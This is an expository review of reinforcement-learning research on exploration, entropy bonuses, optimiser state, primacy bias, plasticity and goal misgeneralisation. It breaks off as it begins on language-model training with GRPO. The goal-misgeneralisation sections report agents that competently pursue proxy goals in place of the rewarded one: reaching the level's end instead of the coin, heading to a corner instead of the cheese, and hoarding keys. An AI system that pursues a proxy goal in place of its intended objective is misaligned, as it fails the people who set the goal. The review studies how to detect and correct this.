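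For larger environments, Jiang and colleagues developed EDE, which favours actions whose values are uncertain because the agent lacks data. The network has several output heads, each of which predicts a distribution of possible returns. If two heads both predict returns of 0 and 10 with equal probability, the outcome is uncertain but the heads agree, so EDE does not attribute the uncertainty to a lack of data. If one head predicts a return of 4 with certainty and the other predicts 6 with certainty, their predictions have a variance of 1, which gives the agent a reason to try the action.

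On the ProcGen games, EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. EDE's average over the middle half of the scores was more than twice QR-DQN's. In Crafter, a survival game with a new world in every episode, replacing only the exploration rule of an existing agent raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%.

These gains are harder to interpret than the grid results. Better exploration also helps an agent solve its training levels, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this alone can raise test scores. Crafter has practically unlimited training worlds, so its score does not separate training performance from test performance. The kind of exploration also mattered, because agents did significantly worse on new ProcGen levels when their exploration bonus also counted randomness that no amount of data can remove.

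In the 5 by 5 grid, an agent could practise the test states during training. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) asked why exploration might also help in states that no training episode can reach. They built a cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre and four training tasks, each with its own starting arm and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour alone predicts the right action. An agent could learn to move down whenever it sees a certain colour, instead of learning to move towards the centre. In the other cells the agent can reach, the best action varies even when the colour is the same, so the colour rule fails.

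Explore-Go begins each episode with up to eight random steps, then trains PPO only on the steps that follow. Across 100 seeds, ordinary PPO solved the training tasks but did not consistently solve tasks with a new background colour. Explore-Go learned more slowly, but it reached similar training performance and did significantly better with the new colour. Both agents had the same reward and goal, but Explore-Go also trained from extra starting cells, which provided evidence against the colour rule.

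The results on ProcGen were mixed. A separate agent that sought out novelty controlled up to the first 200 steps of each episode. Test scores did not differ significantly from those of PPO alone in 11 of the 16 games, and looked better in three and worse in two. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent found few useful states. Its steps also counted towards the training budget, so the PPO agent had less data to learn from.

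### What an entropy bonus rewards

An entropy bonus encourages exploration by explicitly rewarding more random policies. The added randomness also changes which states the agent visits and which weights it passes through during training, although the objective doesn't specify these effects. Claims about these implicit effects need separate evidence from claims about the explicit reward for randomness.

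Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, analysed the explicit part. They proved that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to maximising the reward under the worst change that an adversary can make within a certain budget. For a single choice, the adversary sees the policy and may replace the rewards $r$ by any $\tilde r$ that satisfy

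$$\ln\sum_a \exp\!\big(r(a)-\tilde r(a)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The policy's worst-case expected reward is then its original expected reward plus its entropy minus $\epsilon$.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 2 and 1, and the adversary has a budget of $\ln 2$, the smallest that allows it to leave the rewards unchanged. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can cut that action's reward to 1.31. The policy with the best worst case takes the better action 73% of the time. The adversary's best response is then to make both actions worth 1.62, so the agent gets 1.62 whichever it takes. With this policy, the agent earns 1.73 on the original rewards instead of 2.

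Their result for changes in how the environment responds to actions is weaker. It gives a lower bound on the worst case, and it requires training the agent on a pessimistic reward that includes the logarithm of the original one. Computing this reward generally requires knowing the environment's randomness. The set of disturbances the guarantee covers grows with the policy's entropy. In an experiment that moved an object mid-episode, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient coped with larger shifts.

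Eysenbach and Levine also tested whether adding random noise to an agent's actions would work as well as training with a bonus. They trained agents to cross a plane without entering penalized regions, then added an obstacle. The agent trained without a bonus always hit the obstacle. Adding noise to its actions got it past the obstacle but also pushed it into the penalized regions. The agent trained with a bonus had learned to act precisely near those regions and randomly elsewhere, so it often avoided both them and the obstacle.

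Some tasks leave little room for random variation in actions. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) constructed an example in which the agent first chooses between two states and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. An agent that maximises reward should choose the good state.

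With an entropy coefficient of 1, the agent chooses the bad state. The entropy of a uniform choice from an interval is the logarithm of its length. In the bad state the agent can use the whole interval, of length 2, so its reward plus entropy is $-1+\ln 2\approx-0.31$. In the good state it has to stay within an interval of length 0.2, so the total is $1+\ln 0.2\approx-0.61$. With their discount factor of 0.99, these totals become −0.304 and −0.603. The agent prefers the good state if the coefficient is below about 0.87, because that state's reward is higher by 2 and its entropy is lower by $\ln 10\approx2.3$.

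Zhang and colleagues generalised the example to any environment with continuous actions. They can insert states that make the entropy-seeking agent behave arbitrarily badly at a chosen point, without changing the policy that maximises reward alone. Their theorem shows how large the damage can be but not how often natural environments have this structure.

One study compared SAC, which uses an entropy bonus, with PPO without one. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadcopter with realistic dynamics and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and hopping. The two algorithms differ in much more than the bonus, so a test of a modified SAC gives better evidence about the bonus itself. The modified version trained a second value estimate without the entropy term and used it wherever the two estimates disagreed strongly.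 It controlled both the vehicle and the quadcopter better than standard SAC.

These findings do not contradict the robustness theorem. An entropy bonus favours states from which many actions lead to acceptable results. This helps when there are many ways to succeed, because one of them may still work after a disturbance. But when success requires one precise action, the same preference can lead the agent to a state where every action is equally mediocre.

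### What remains after the bonus is gone

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to control two chaotic systems, Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, with five different starting values for the entropy coefficient and ten runs for each. The coefficient fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training. All agents then had the same objective, so the entropy bonus could affect the final policies only through its lasting effects on the agents' weights and behaviour.

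The researchers then added noise to the agents' observations and measured how much worse they performed. On the Lorenz system, agents with a larger initial bonus were more robust. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, robustness improved as the initial bonus increased to an intermediate value, then worsened at the largest value. The product of the norms of the network's layers, which limits how sharply the actions can change with the observation, followed the same pattern on both systems. The temporary bonus, an explicit preference, therefore left a lasting implicit preference that did not always improve robustness.

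The evidence that these agents had found flatter solutions is less direct. Earlier work had associated entropy bonuses with flat solutions, around which small changes in the weights barely affect the return. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues measured the Fisher information, which reflects how strongly the probabilities of actions respond to the weights, and found that the more robust agents tended to have less of it. But these policies added Gaussian noise to a mean action, and the Fisher information of the weights that set the mean is inversely proportional to the variance of that noise. An agent that stayed noisier would therefore score lower even if its mean actions were no smoother. The correlation is informative, but it does not establish that flatness caused the robustness.

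### The coin or the end of the level

An agent can cope well with a changed environment and still do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a case where an agent earns little reward in a new environment and behaves there more like an agent maximising some other reward than like an arbitrary policy. "Goal" therefore describes the agent's behaviour, and more than one goal may fit it.

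Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed it at random, the agent still competently reached the end and generally ignored the coin.

The number of coins collected understates the problem, because an agent on its way to the end often runs into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained such an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, this small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues computed how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see, and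 their own agents missed it somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have influenced them weakly.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents pursued the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. It had never seen a coin in the left or middle part of a level during training, so the network had extended the intended goal well beyond its data.

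An agent in a maze needed more varied training to stop relying on location. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner wherever they later put the cheese. They then trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

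An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the intended goal as a goal in itself. In another task, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward.

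### Selecting levels by regret

If a few informative levels can correct the goal, a training method might look for them automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a different objective rules out the corner-seeking policies that ordinary training allows when such levels are rare. The objective is to minimise the regret under the worst possible distribution of levels $\Lambda$:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\Lambda\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

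where $G$ is the expected regret. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible value is zero. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution, including the one it meets after training.

Suppose the corner-seeking mouse loses a full return of 1 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, which happens in 2% of the training levels. Its average regret is 0.02, so a training run that stops within 0.05 of the optimum can end at this policy. If an adversary picks only levels with the cheese elsewhere, the regret rises to 1 and training can no longer stop there. An inductive bias toward the corner cannot change this, but the guarantee assumes that the adversary can find those levels and that the reward is correct in them.

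To test this in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on mazes in which the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. They varied the share of levels that had the cheese elsewhere, from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training, which samples levels at these fixed rates, produced agents that went to the corner until the share reached about 10%. The alternative methods estimated the agent's regret in each level, stored the levels with the highest regret and trained on those. All of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese when the share was 1%, and some did so at lower shares.

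The agents had the same kind of network, used PPO and received the same reward. Only the selection of levels differed, and it determined which goal they learned. The cheese was away from the corner in a much larger proportion of the stored levels than of the original distribution, so a corner-seeking policy lost reward far more often.

Selection could make informative levels more common only if some turned up. When none did, the methods failed unless the researchers let them edit levels in ways that could move the cheese. Poor estimates of regret also caused problems in a task with keys and chests, where the methods estimated the best possible return from the highest return so far. High returns were rare in the informative levels, so the methods underestimated the regret there. One of them, ACCEL, did worse than standard training. When it was given exact regret from a program that solved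 each level, ACCEL worked for every nonzero share of informative levels that the researchers tried.

### Easier games, lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested Atari agents on games whose memory they had changed to make them easier or to alter them in ways that should not matter. Harder versions would reveal little about what an agent has learned, since even a sound policy might fail on them. In one version of *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. In a version of *Pong*, the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball approaches the agent.

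More than 120 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and an altered version. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the maze had a new layout. The trained agents mostly did worse on the altered versions. IMPALA, the best of the standard agents, lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost even more.

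A possible explanation comes from *Pong*, where the opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle indicates the height of the ball. Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents rely on this cue and do badly when the opponent disappears or changes its behaviour. Maps of the important parts of the screen had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as if the agents were tracking the ball.

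Most of these failures are not goal misgeneralisation as Langosco and colleagues define it, because the agent is not competently pursuing another goal. An agent that misses the ball because the other paddle has stopped has learned a rule that gives the right action as long as the opponent behaves as usual. Agents given a list of objects instead of the raw image coped well with changed colours but still did badly after most changes to the gameplay, so recognising the objects does not prevent an agent from using the wrong one as its cue.

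### Simplicity or missing data

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. "Go right" is arguably simpler than "find the coin". But the original CoinRun levels also contained no evidence against going right, so the missing data alone might seem to explain why agents learned to do it.

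Missing data explains why both goals remain possible, but not why agents with different random seeds consistently learn the same one. The amount of evidence needed to correct the goal varied between tasks. In CoinRun, it was enough for 2% of levels to be informative. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced the corner with a movable dish, 1% was enough for standard training, compared with about 10% for the corner. These networks may be especially inclined to rely on a fixed location, but the tasks also differ in how much reward agents lose by pursuing the wrong goal, so the thresholds don't measure bias alone.

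A cleaner experiment would make the two goals symmetrical. If the coin is always at the end of the level, rewarding the coin and rewarding arrival at the end produce identical data, so the goal that most seeds learn reflects the training procedure. Experimenters could then add a few levels with the coin elsewhere, rewarding one group of agents for reaching the coin and another for reaching the end. Suppose the coin group learned its rewarded goal only when these levels made up 2% of training, while the other group needed only 0.1%. Missing data could not account for the difference, provided that both groups trained on the same recorded episodes and lost the same amount of reward for a mistake.

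Such a result would show a bias, but not that simplicity is its source. To test that, the experimenter would have to change how simple each goal is, for example by making the coin larger or by letting levels run in random directions, and check whether the preference changes accordingly. The experimenter would also need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on what the agents learn, because otherwise calling a goal "simple" would just mean that the agents learned it. One such measure is the complexity that Elliott and colleagues tracked during training on the cheese task.

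The nearest existing experiment is in Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agents learned to reach a single object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Colour and shape identified the object equally well, so training gave no reason to prefer either. The researchers then tested each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects. Each agent played 100 episodes with every one of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

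The choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores determined the probability of choosing one object over the other. For example, if an agent prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, it should prefer A to C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross had the strongest influence.

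However, agents do not always prefer shape to colour. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, in 89% of 102 trials. The two studies used different objects, images and networks, and neither measured how simple the competing features were for its network.

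Most of Brown and Young's agents went through a second stage of training with a different object. Preferences from the first stage often survived, even for features the new object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could then change the final preferences considerably, even though the agents had trained on the same two objects. Neither a gap in the data nor a fixed ranking of goals by simplicity can explain that difference, because both would be the same in either order.

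## Experiments on the optimiser and on what happens inside the network

The order of training changed the final preferences of Brown and Young's agents, so early training must have left traces that later training did not erase. Such traces can persist in the weights, in the optimiser's running averages and, for many agents, in a replay buffer of past experience that they keep training on.

### How old gradients enter a new update

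For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$, as momentum does, and a running average $v$ of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

Each update moves the weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt v$, after correcting both averages for starting at zero. At the usual settings of $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the latest gradient makes up 10% of $m$ but only 0.1% of $v$. The influence of an old gradient halves about every 7 updates in $m$ and every 693 in $v$.

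In reinforcement learning, those old gradients come from data that an earlier policy collected and, in TD learning, from earlier targets. Suppose the estimate for a state has long been 0.4 below its target, so $m$ pushes it upwards with a strength of 0.4. Then the estimate for the next state drops, which puts the target 0.2 below the current estimate. If the learning rate is small enough that the estimate barely moves, the upward push after $n$ more updates is $0.6\times0.9^n-0.2$. This stays positive for ten updates, so momentum keeps raising an estimate that is already too high.

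Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2021), in *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning*, call such gradients doubly stale because, after they are computed, both the weights and the targets change. To measure the effect, they compared ordinary momentum with an ideal version that needs more computation, since it recomputes all recent gradients with the current weights before averaging them. In supervised learning, the ideal version fitted a curve only slightly better and did worse at recognising photographed house numbers. In TD learning, it made a clear difference to how quickly a network learned the values of a fixed policy for driving a car up a hill.

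The difference vanished when they replaced the network with a linear function of localised features. With such features, an update at one state hardly changes the estimates at others, so the targets barely move. Stale momentum therefore matters most when states share weights. But these tests used a fixed policy, so they show an effect on the speed and accuracy of value learning, not on which policy an agent learns.

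### Resetting the optimiser

DQN computes its targets with a frozen copy of the network and replaces the copy every few thousand updates, so its targets change abruptly. In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023), Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach reset Adam's averages to zero at each replacement in Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. On 12 Atari games with ten seeds each, resetting helped whether the copy lasted for 500 updates or 8,000. It also raised the mean and median scores across 55 games.

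They argued that the old averages contaminate the new updates. The average cosine between $m$ and the current gradient was 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. This drop may overstate the change. The paper's formulas include the latest gradient in $m$, which would give a cosine of about 0.44 even if successive gradients were unrelated. The value near zero suggests that the second measurement used $m$ without the new gradient.

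Resetting $v$ alone helped a lot, while resetting $m$ alone did not help, which is consistent with $v$ averaging over many more past steps. Resetting at random times also helped moderately, so the benefit does not come only from discarding old averages when the targets change.

Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what a long memory in $v$ does when the size of the gradient changes. Suppose a gradient has been constant for a long time and then grows by a factor of $k$. After $n$ further updates, the size of Adam's step, in multiples of the learning rate, is

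$$\frac{\beta_1^{n}+k\,(1-\beta_1^{n})}{\sqrt{\beta_2^{n}+k^2(1-\beta_2^{n})}}$$

A constant gradient gives a step of 1. After the gradient jumps, the average $m$ catches up within a few dozen updates while the average $v$ is still far too small, so the steps are too large. Adam-Rel addresses this by keeping both averages but restarting the step counter that Adam uses for bias correction. The table shows step sizes calculated from the paper's formulas.

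| Updates since the change | Adam, gradient 100 times larger | Adam-Rel, gradient 100 times larger | Adam-Rel, gradient unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

By the same formula, Adam's steps fall to under 2% of their normal size within 50 updates if the gradient becomes 100 times smaller. They are still only half their normal size after 8,000 updates, when DQN would be replacing its targets again.

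On ten Atari games, DQN reached 65.7% of human performance with Adam-Rel, 28.8% with ordinary Adam and 23.5% with a full reset. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the old averages contain useful information, which contradicts the contamination hypothesis. They also repeated the test on the games from the 2023 study, where their full-reset agents roughly matched that study's published returns but still did worse than ordinary Adam. The two studies may therefore disagree mainly because ordinary Adam did better in the later one, which tuned Adam's learning rate separately.

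It is less certain that Adam-Rel works by preventing oversized steps. Setting $\beta_1=\beta_2$ also prevents them, because the step after a very large jump in the gradient is then $\sqrt{1-\beta^n}$, which never exceeds 1. Yet when Ellis and colleagues trained PPO agents on Craftax, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, equal coefficients did not do significantly better than the default ones, while Adam-Rel did. The last column of the table shows that Adam-Rel takes smaller steps even when the gradient hasn't changed, so part of its gain may come from what is in effect a learning-rate schedule.

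In a third study, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) periodically gave some or all of an agent's layers new random weights, and found that also resetting Adam's averages made almost no difference. Their explanation is that the averages adapt quickly, and the time between resets supports this. The old gradients' share of $v$ takes about 4,600 updates to fall to 1%. That is more than half of the 8,000 updates between target changes in DQN, but only about 2% of the 200,000 steps between resets in Nikishin and colleagues' SAC agents, even at one update per step. SAC also changes its targets gradually, and Asadi and colleagues found only a small benefit from resetting the optimiser there.

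Adam's memory is therefore too short to preserve a preference through a whole run by itself. It can have a lasting effect only by changing the weights or the data the agent collects.

### Early data and the primacy bias

Nikishin and colleagues define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. Their most extreme test used a SAC agent learning to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated it 100,000 times on those alone and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

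Ordinary training also favours early data, though much less. If an agent draws one stored transition at random at every step for a million steps, it will draw a transition from step 100 about nine times on average, but one from step 500,000 only 0.7 times. The 100,000 extra updates added 1,000 draws for each of the first 100 transitions. Larger batches multiply all these numbers by the same factor.

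A second experiment tested whether the agent had failed to collect useful data. A SAC agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly. The researchers then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised copy, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough to learn from, but the first network could not use them.

Periodic resets give a single agent the same advantage. The researchers kept the replay buffer and reinitialised the whole network for SAC, the last three of seven layers for DrQ (which learns from images), and only the final layer for SPR (an Atari agent). Each score below is the mean of the middle half of the results, and SPR's scores are relative to human performance.

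| Agent | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| SAC, simulated control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, control from images | 569 | 762 |

The benefit of resets grew with the number of updates per step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. They made little difference on tasks where the agent already succeeded without them, and emptying the replay buffer at each reset badly hurt performance. Resets also helped when the new weights came from the same random seed as the original ones, so the benefit did not come from replacing unlucky starting weights.

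The primacy bias makes the outcome depend on the order of the data. For a fixed set of independent observations, order makes no difference under Bayes' rule, which multiplies their probabilities. It also makes no difference in the two-weight example of gradient descent. A linear model that starts from zero reaches the same shortest solution after training to convergence on all the equations, however long it first trained on just one. This is not guaranteed for a deep network, because early training changes the features that later training has to build on. The failed SAC agent and its replacement had access to the same stored experience, but the failed agent had trained on the early part first and for a long time.

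*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why new data have little effect. After $k$ episodes, the latest one makes up $1/k$ of the buffer. If the network already minimises the error on the older data and the targets have not changed, the older data contribute no gradient. The starting gradient is then $1/k$ times the gradient from the latest episode alone, or 1% of it after 100 episodes.

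Their remedy is to sample transitions less often as they age, down to a minimum rate. This improved several agents, including SAC with the SimBa architecture. They emphasise the size of the gradient, but if all gradients shrank gradually and by the same proportion, Adam's division would largely cancel the effect. The greater problem may be that the signal from new data gets lost in the noise of batches drawn mostly from old data. Rebalancing the samples doesn't solve everything, since SPR already sampled some transitions more often than others and still benefited from resets.

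### Effective rank and what it indicates

One proposed explanation for why a trained network stops learning is that its features have become too alike. To measure this, researchers pass many situations through the network and record the outputs of its last hidden layer in a matrix with one row per situation. The singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots\ge s_D$ of this matrix measure how strongly the features vary along each of $D$ independent directions. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of their sum:

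$$\min\Big\{k:\ \frac{s_1+\dots+s_k}{s_1+\dots+s_D}\ge0.99\Big\}$$

If the singular values are 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5, the first two account for 90% of the total and the first three for 99.5%, so the effective rank is 3. If they are 99.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the effective rank is 1. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, because it counts every nonzero singular value equally.

In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kumar, Agarwal, Ghosh and Levine reported that TD learning makes the effective rank collapse, and that performance declined along with it in many Atari games. They attributed the collapse partly to repeated training on the network's own estimates. For example, if each round of fitting preserved 99% of a strong component of the values and 80% of a weak one, 20 rounds would leave 82% of the strong component but only 1% of the weak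 one. Their theory covered simplified models, including linear networks with very small learning rates.

Gulcehre and colleagues saw this link disappear in a broad search that varied learning rates, activation functions, dataset sizes and additional training losses. Some agents had collapsed features and high returns, and others had rich features and low returns. In a search over 256 configurations on the games *Asterix* and *Gravitar*, rank and return were strongly correlated in networks with ReLU units but not in networks with tanh units, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1. Replacing ReLU with tanh raised the effective rank by about 67 on average but did not reliably improve returns.

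The same low rank can also occur at different stages of learning. In DQN with ReLU units, the rank collapsed within the first few updates without harming performance, then rose as the agent learned more complex behaviour. In some long runs it collapsed again, often along with the return. After 20 million updates, agents with very low learning rates had a low rank because they were still in the first stage, while agents with high learning rates had a low rank because they had reached the second collapse.

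The evidence still supports the narrower claim that a late collapse in rank often signals poor performance when a ReLU network trains for a long time on fixed data with TD learning. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute both the low rank and the poor performance at that stage to many dead ReLU units, which output zero for every input and so receive no gradient. If dead units cause both, raising the rank by other means need not improve the agent.

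### Policy noise and the loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when training makes it worse at learning something new. Researchers have attributed this to low rank, dead units and a sharply curved loss. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) showed that too little exploration can cause some of these symptoms in PPO agents with continuous actions.

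Such an agent usually adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a mean action $\mu$. The gradient of the log-probability of an action $a$ with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Since $a$ typically differs from $\mu$ by about $\sigma$, the gradient is typically about $1/\sigma$ in size. The second derivative, or curvature, has size $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes about 10 times larger and the curvature 100 times larger, even if the mean action stays the same. The paper proves corresponding lower bounds for PPO's full objective, under assumptions about how the gradients and curvature vary. In experiments that repeatedly reset $\sigma$ during training, the measured exponents were close to 1 for the gradient and 2 for the curvature.

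Grieco and colleagues then used a standard test in which a simulated four-legged robot has to adapt to a new level of friction every two million steps. Ordinary PPO eventually collapsed. An L2 penalty on large weights, combined with adjusted Adam settings, prevented the collapse and kept $\sigma$ higher. They therefore trained ordinary PPO again but made $\sigma$ follow the same course as in the penalised runs. It performed about as well, so the explicit penalty on the weights had apparently worked by preserving exploration.

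In another test, to separate the curvature problem from the lack of exploration, the researchers let $\sigma$ shrink as in ordinary PPO but reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$. Training no longer collapsed, but the ability to adapt did not return, and the reward stayed just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. The runs with a matched $\sigma$ make it likely that a lack of exploration caused the low reward, but this test alone doesn't show that, because smaller steps also slow learning.

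The researchers also locked one joint of a simulated robot arm after training. When they reset $\sigma$ to its initial value, agents learned to reach the targets again within 100 iterations, much faster than agents with an entropy bonus or no intervention. The advantage also appeared on a real arm, although they tested only one trained policy per method on it. The theory applies only to policies with this kind of Gaussian noise, so it does not explain the loss of plasticity in DQN.

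### Curvature and second-order optimisers

Curvature also limits which solutions an optimiser can settle at. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta\lambda=1.9$, the factor is −0.9 and the weights converge while jumping from side to side, but if $\eta\lambda=2.1$, the factor is −1.1 and they move away. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 200, or above 380 with a momentum coefficient of 0.9. In supervised learning, the largest curvature often rises to this limit and then hovers around it, which is known as the edge of stability.

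In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) looked for this phenomenon in two value-learning methods on simplified Atari games. When DQN trained on recorded data, the curvature rose to the stability limit and stayed near it, but when DQN collected its own data, the curvature levelled off below the limit.

C51, which predicts a probability distribution over returns, showed no clear edge of stability. On recorded data, its curvature usually stayed below the stability limit. When the agent collected its own data, the curvature far exceeded the limit early in training and then fell. C51 uses a cross-entropy loss, while DQN uses a loss that is quadratic for small errors. The learning rate may therefore favour flat solutions in one algorithm but not in another. The study used gradient descent with and without momentum, so it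 doesn't show what happens with Adam. It also didn't establish that flatter solutions earned higher returns.

Second-order optimisers use estimates of curvature to choose their steps. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights. Adam gives each weight a full step, so the output moves twice as far as it would if only one weight moved. An optimiser that accounts for how the weights act together can divide the step between them. Kron does this approximately for whole layers.

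Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared Kron with variants of Adam in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first used RAdam, an Adam variant, to train PQN, a value learner without a replay buffer or frozen targets. As they added layers, gradients vanished and returns collapsed. Kron prevented this without changing the architecture. They also replaced AdamW with Kron in SimBa agents and kept all other settings fixed. As the networks grew, returns fell with AdamW but improved with Kron.

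Their largest reported gain, a median improvement of 83% across 57 Atari games, came from agents that used both Kron and extra connections carrying the image features directly to every later layer, so it doesn't measure Kron's effect alone.

### Faster learning or a different kind of solution

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by their speed. A neural network's loss has many minima, so different optimisers can reach solutions with different properties, and a designer could choose an optimiser for the properties it favours. One of their examples multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's size. With a power of 1 and equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and engineers can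 later remove many of them.

Their own experiments use supervised learning. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Starting from the same weights, networks trained with Shampoo, a second-order optimiser, ended with a lower effective rank than those trained with SGD or AdamW and retained more accuracy on the earlier versions. They tuned each optimiser separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each version, so the difference is unlikely to be due to training speed alone. Lower rank accompanied better retention here, which is another reason not to treat low rank as a defect in itself.

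The reinforcement learning experiments provide weaker support. Showing that two optimisers find different kinds of solution would require agents that earn the same training return but behave differently elsewhere. The studies of resetting, Adam-Rel and Kron instead found different returns after a fixed amount of training, which can mean that one agent learned faster or that the other got stuck. Nikishin and colleagues showed that the history of updates can determine whether an agent ever learns from its data, but their successful and failed agents did not perform equally well. Iordan and colleagues found a property of the solution that depends on the learning rate, but did not test whether it affects behaviour.

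The clearest evidence comes from much smaller problems. Softmax policy gradient and natural policy gradient provably reach different optimal policies from the same starting point. In Yin and colleagues' example, switching from the true gradient to the TD update reversed the agent's preferred action, although both solutions fitted the data. These results compare update rules, not optimisers such as Adam and Kron.

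Gulcehre and colleagues used a set-up that could extend the test to large networks. An active agent collects the data, and a passive agent with different starting weights trains on the same batches in the same order. If both agents started from the same weights but used different optimisers, any difference between them would come from the optimiser. Researchers could then take agents with equal returns and compare how they behave in situations that never occurred in training, such as a maze with the cheese in a new place.

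## Language models: which behaviours reinforcement learning selects

A language model begins reinforcement learning with weights that already produce fluent text, and it explores by sampling its own answers. The base model therefore supplies both the starting weights and the first training data. Its initial probabilities for different answers determine which ones the model samples.

### Training reinforces only what the model samples

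In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO, the method in most of the experiments below, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

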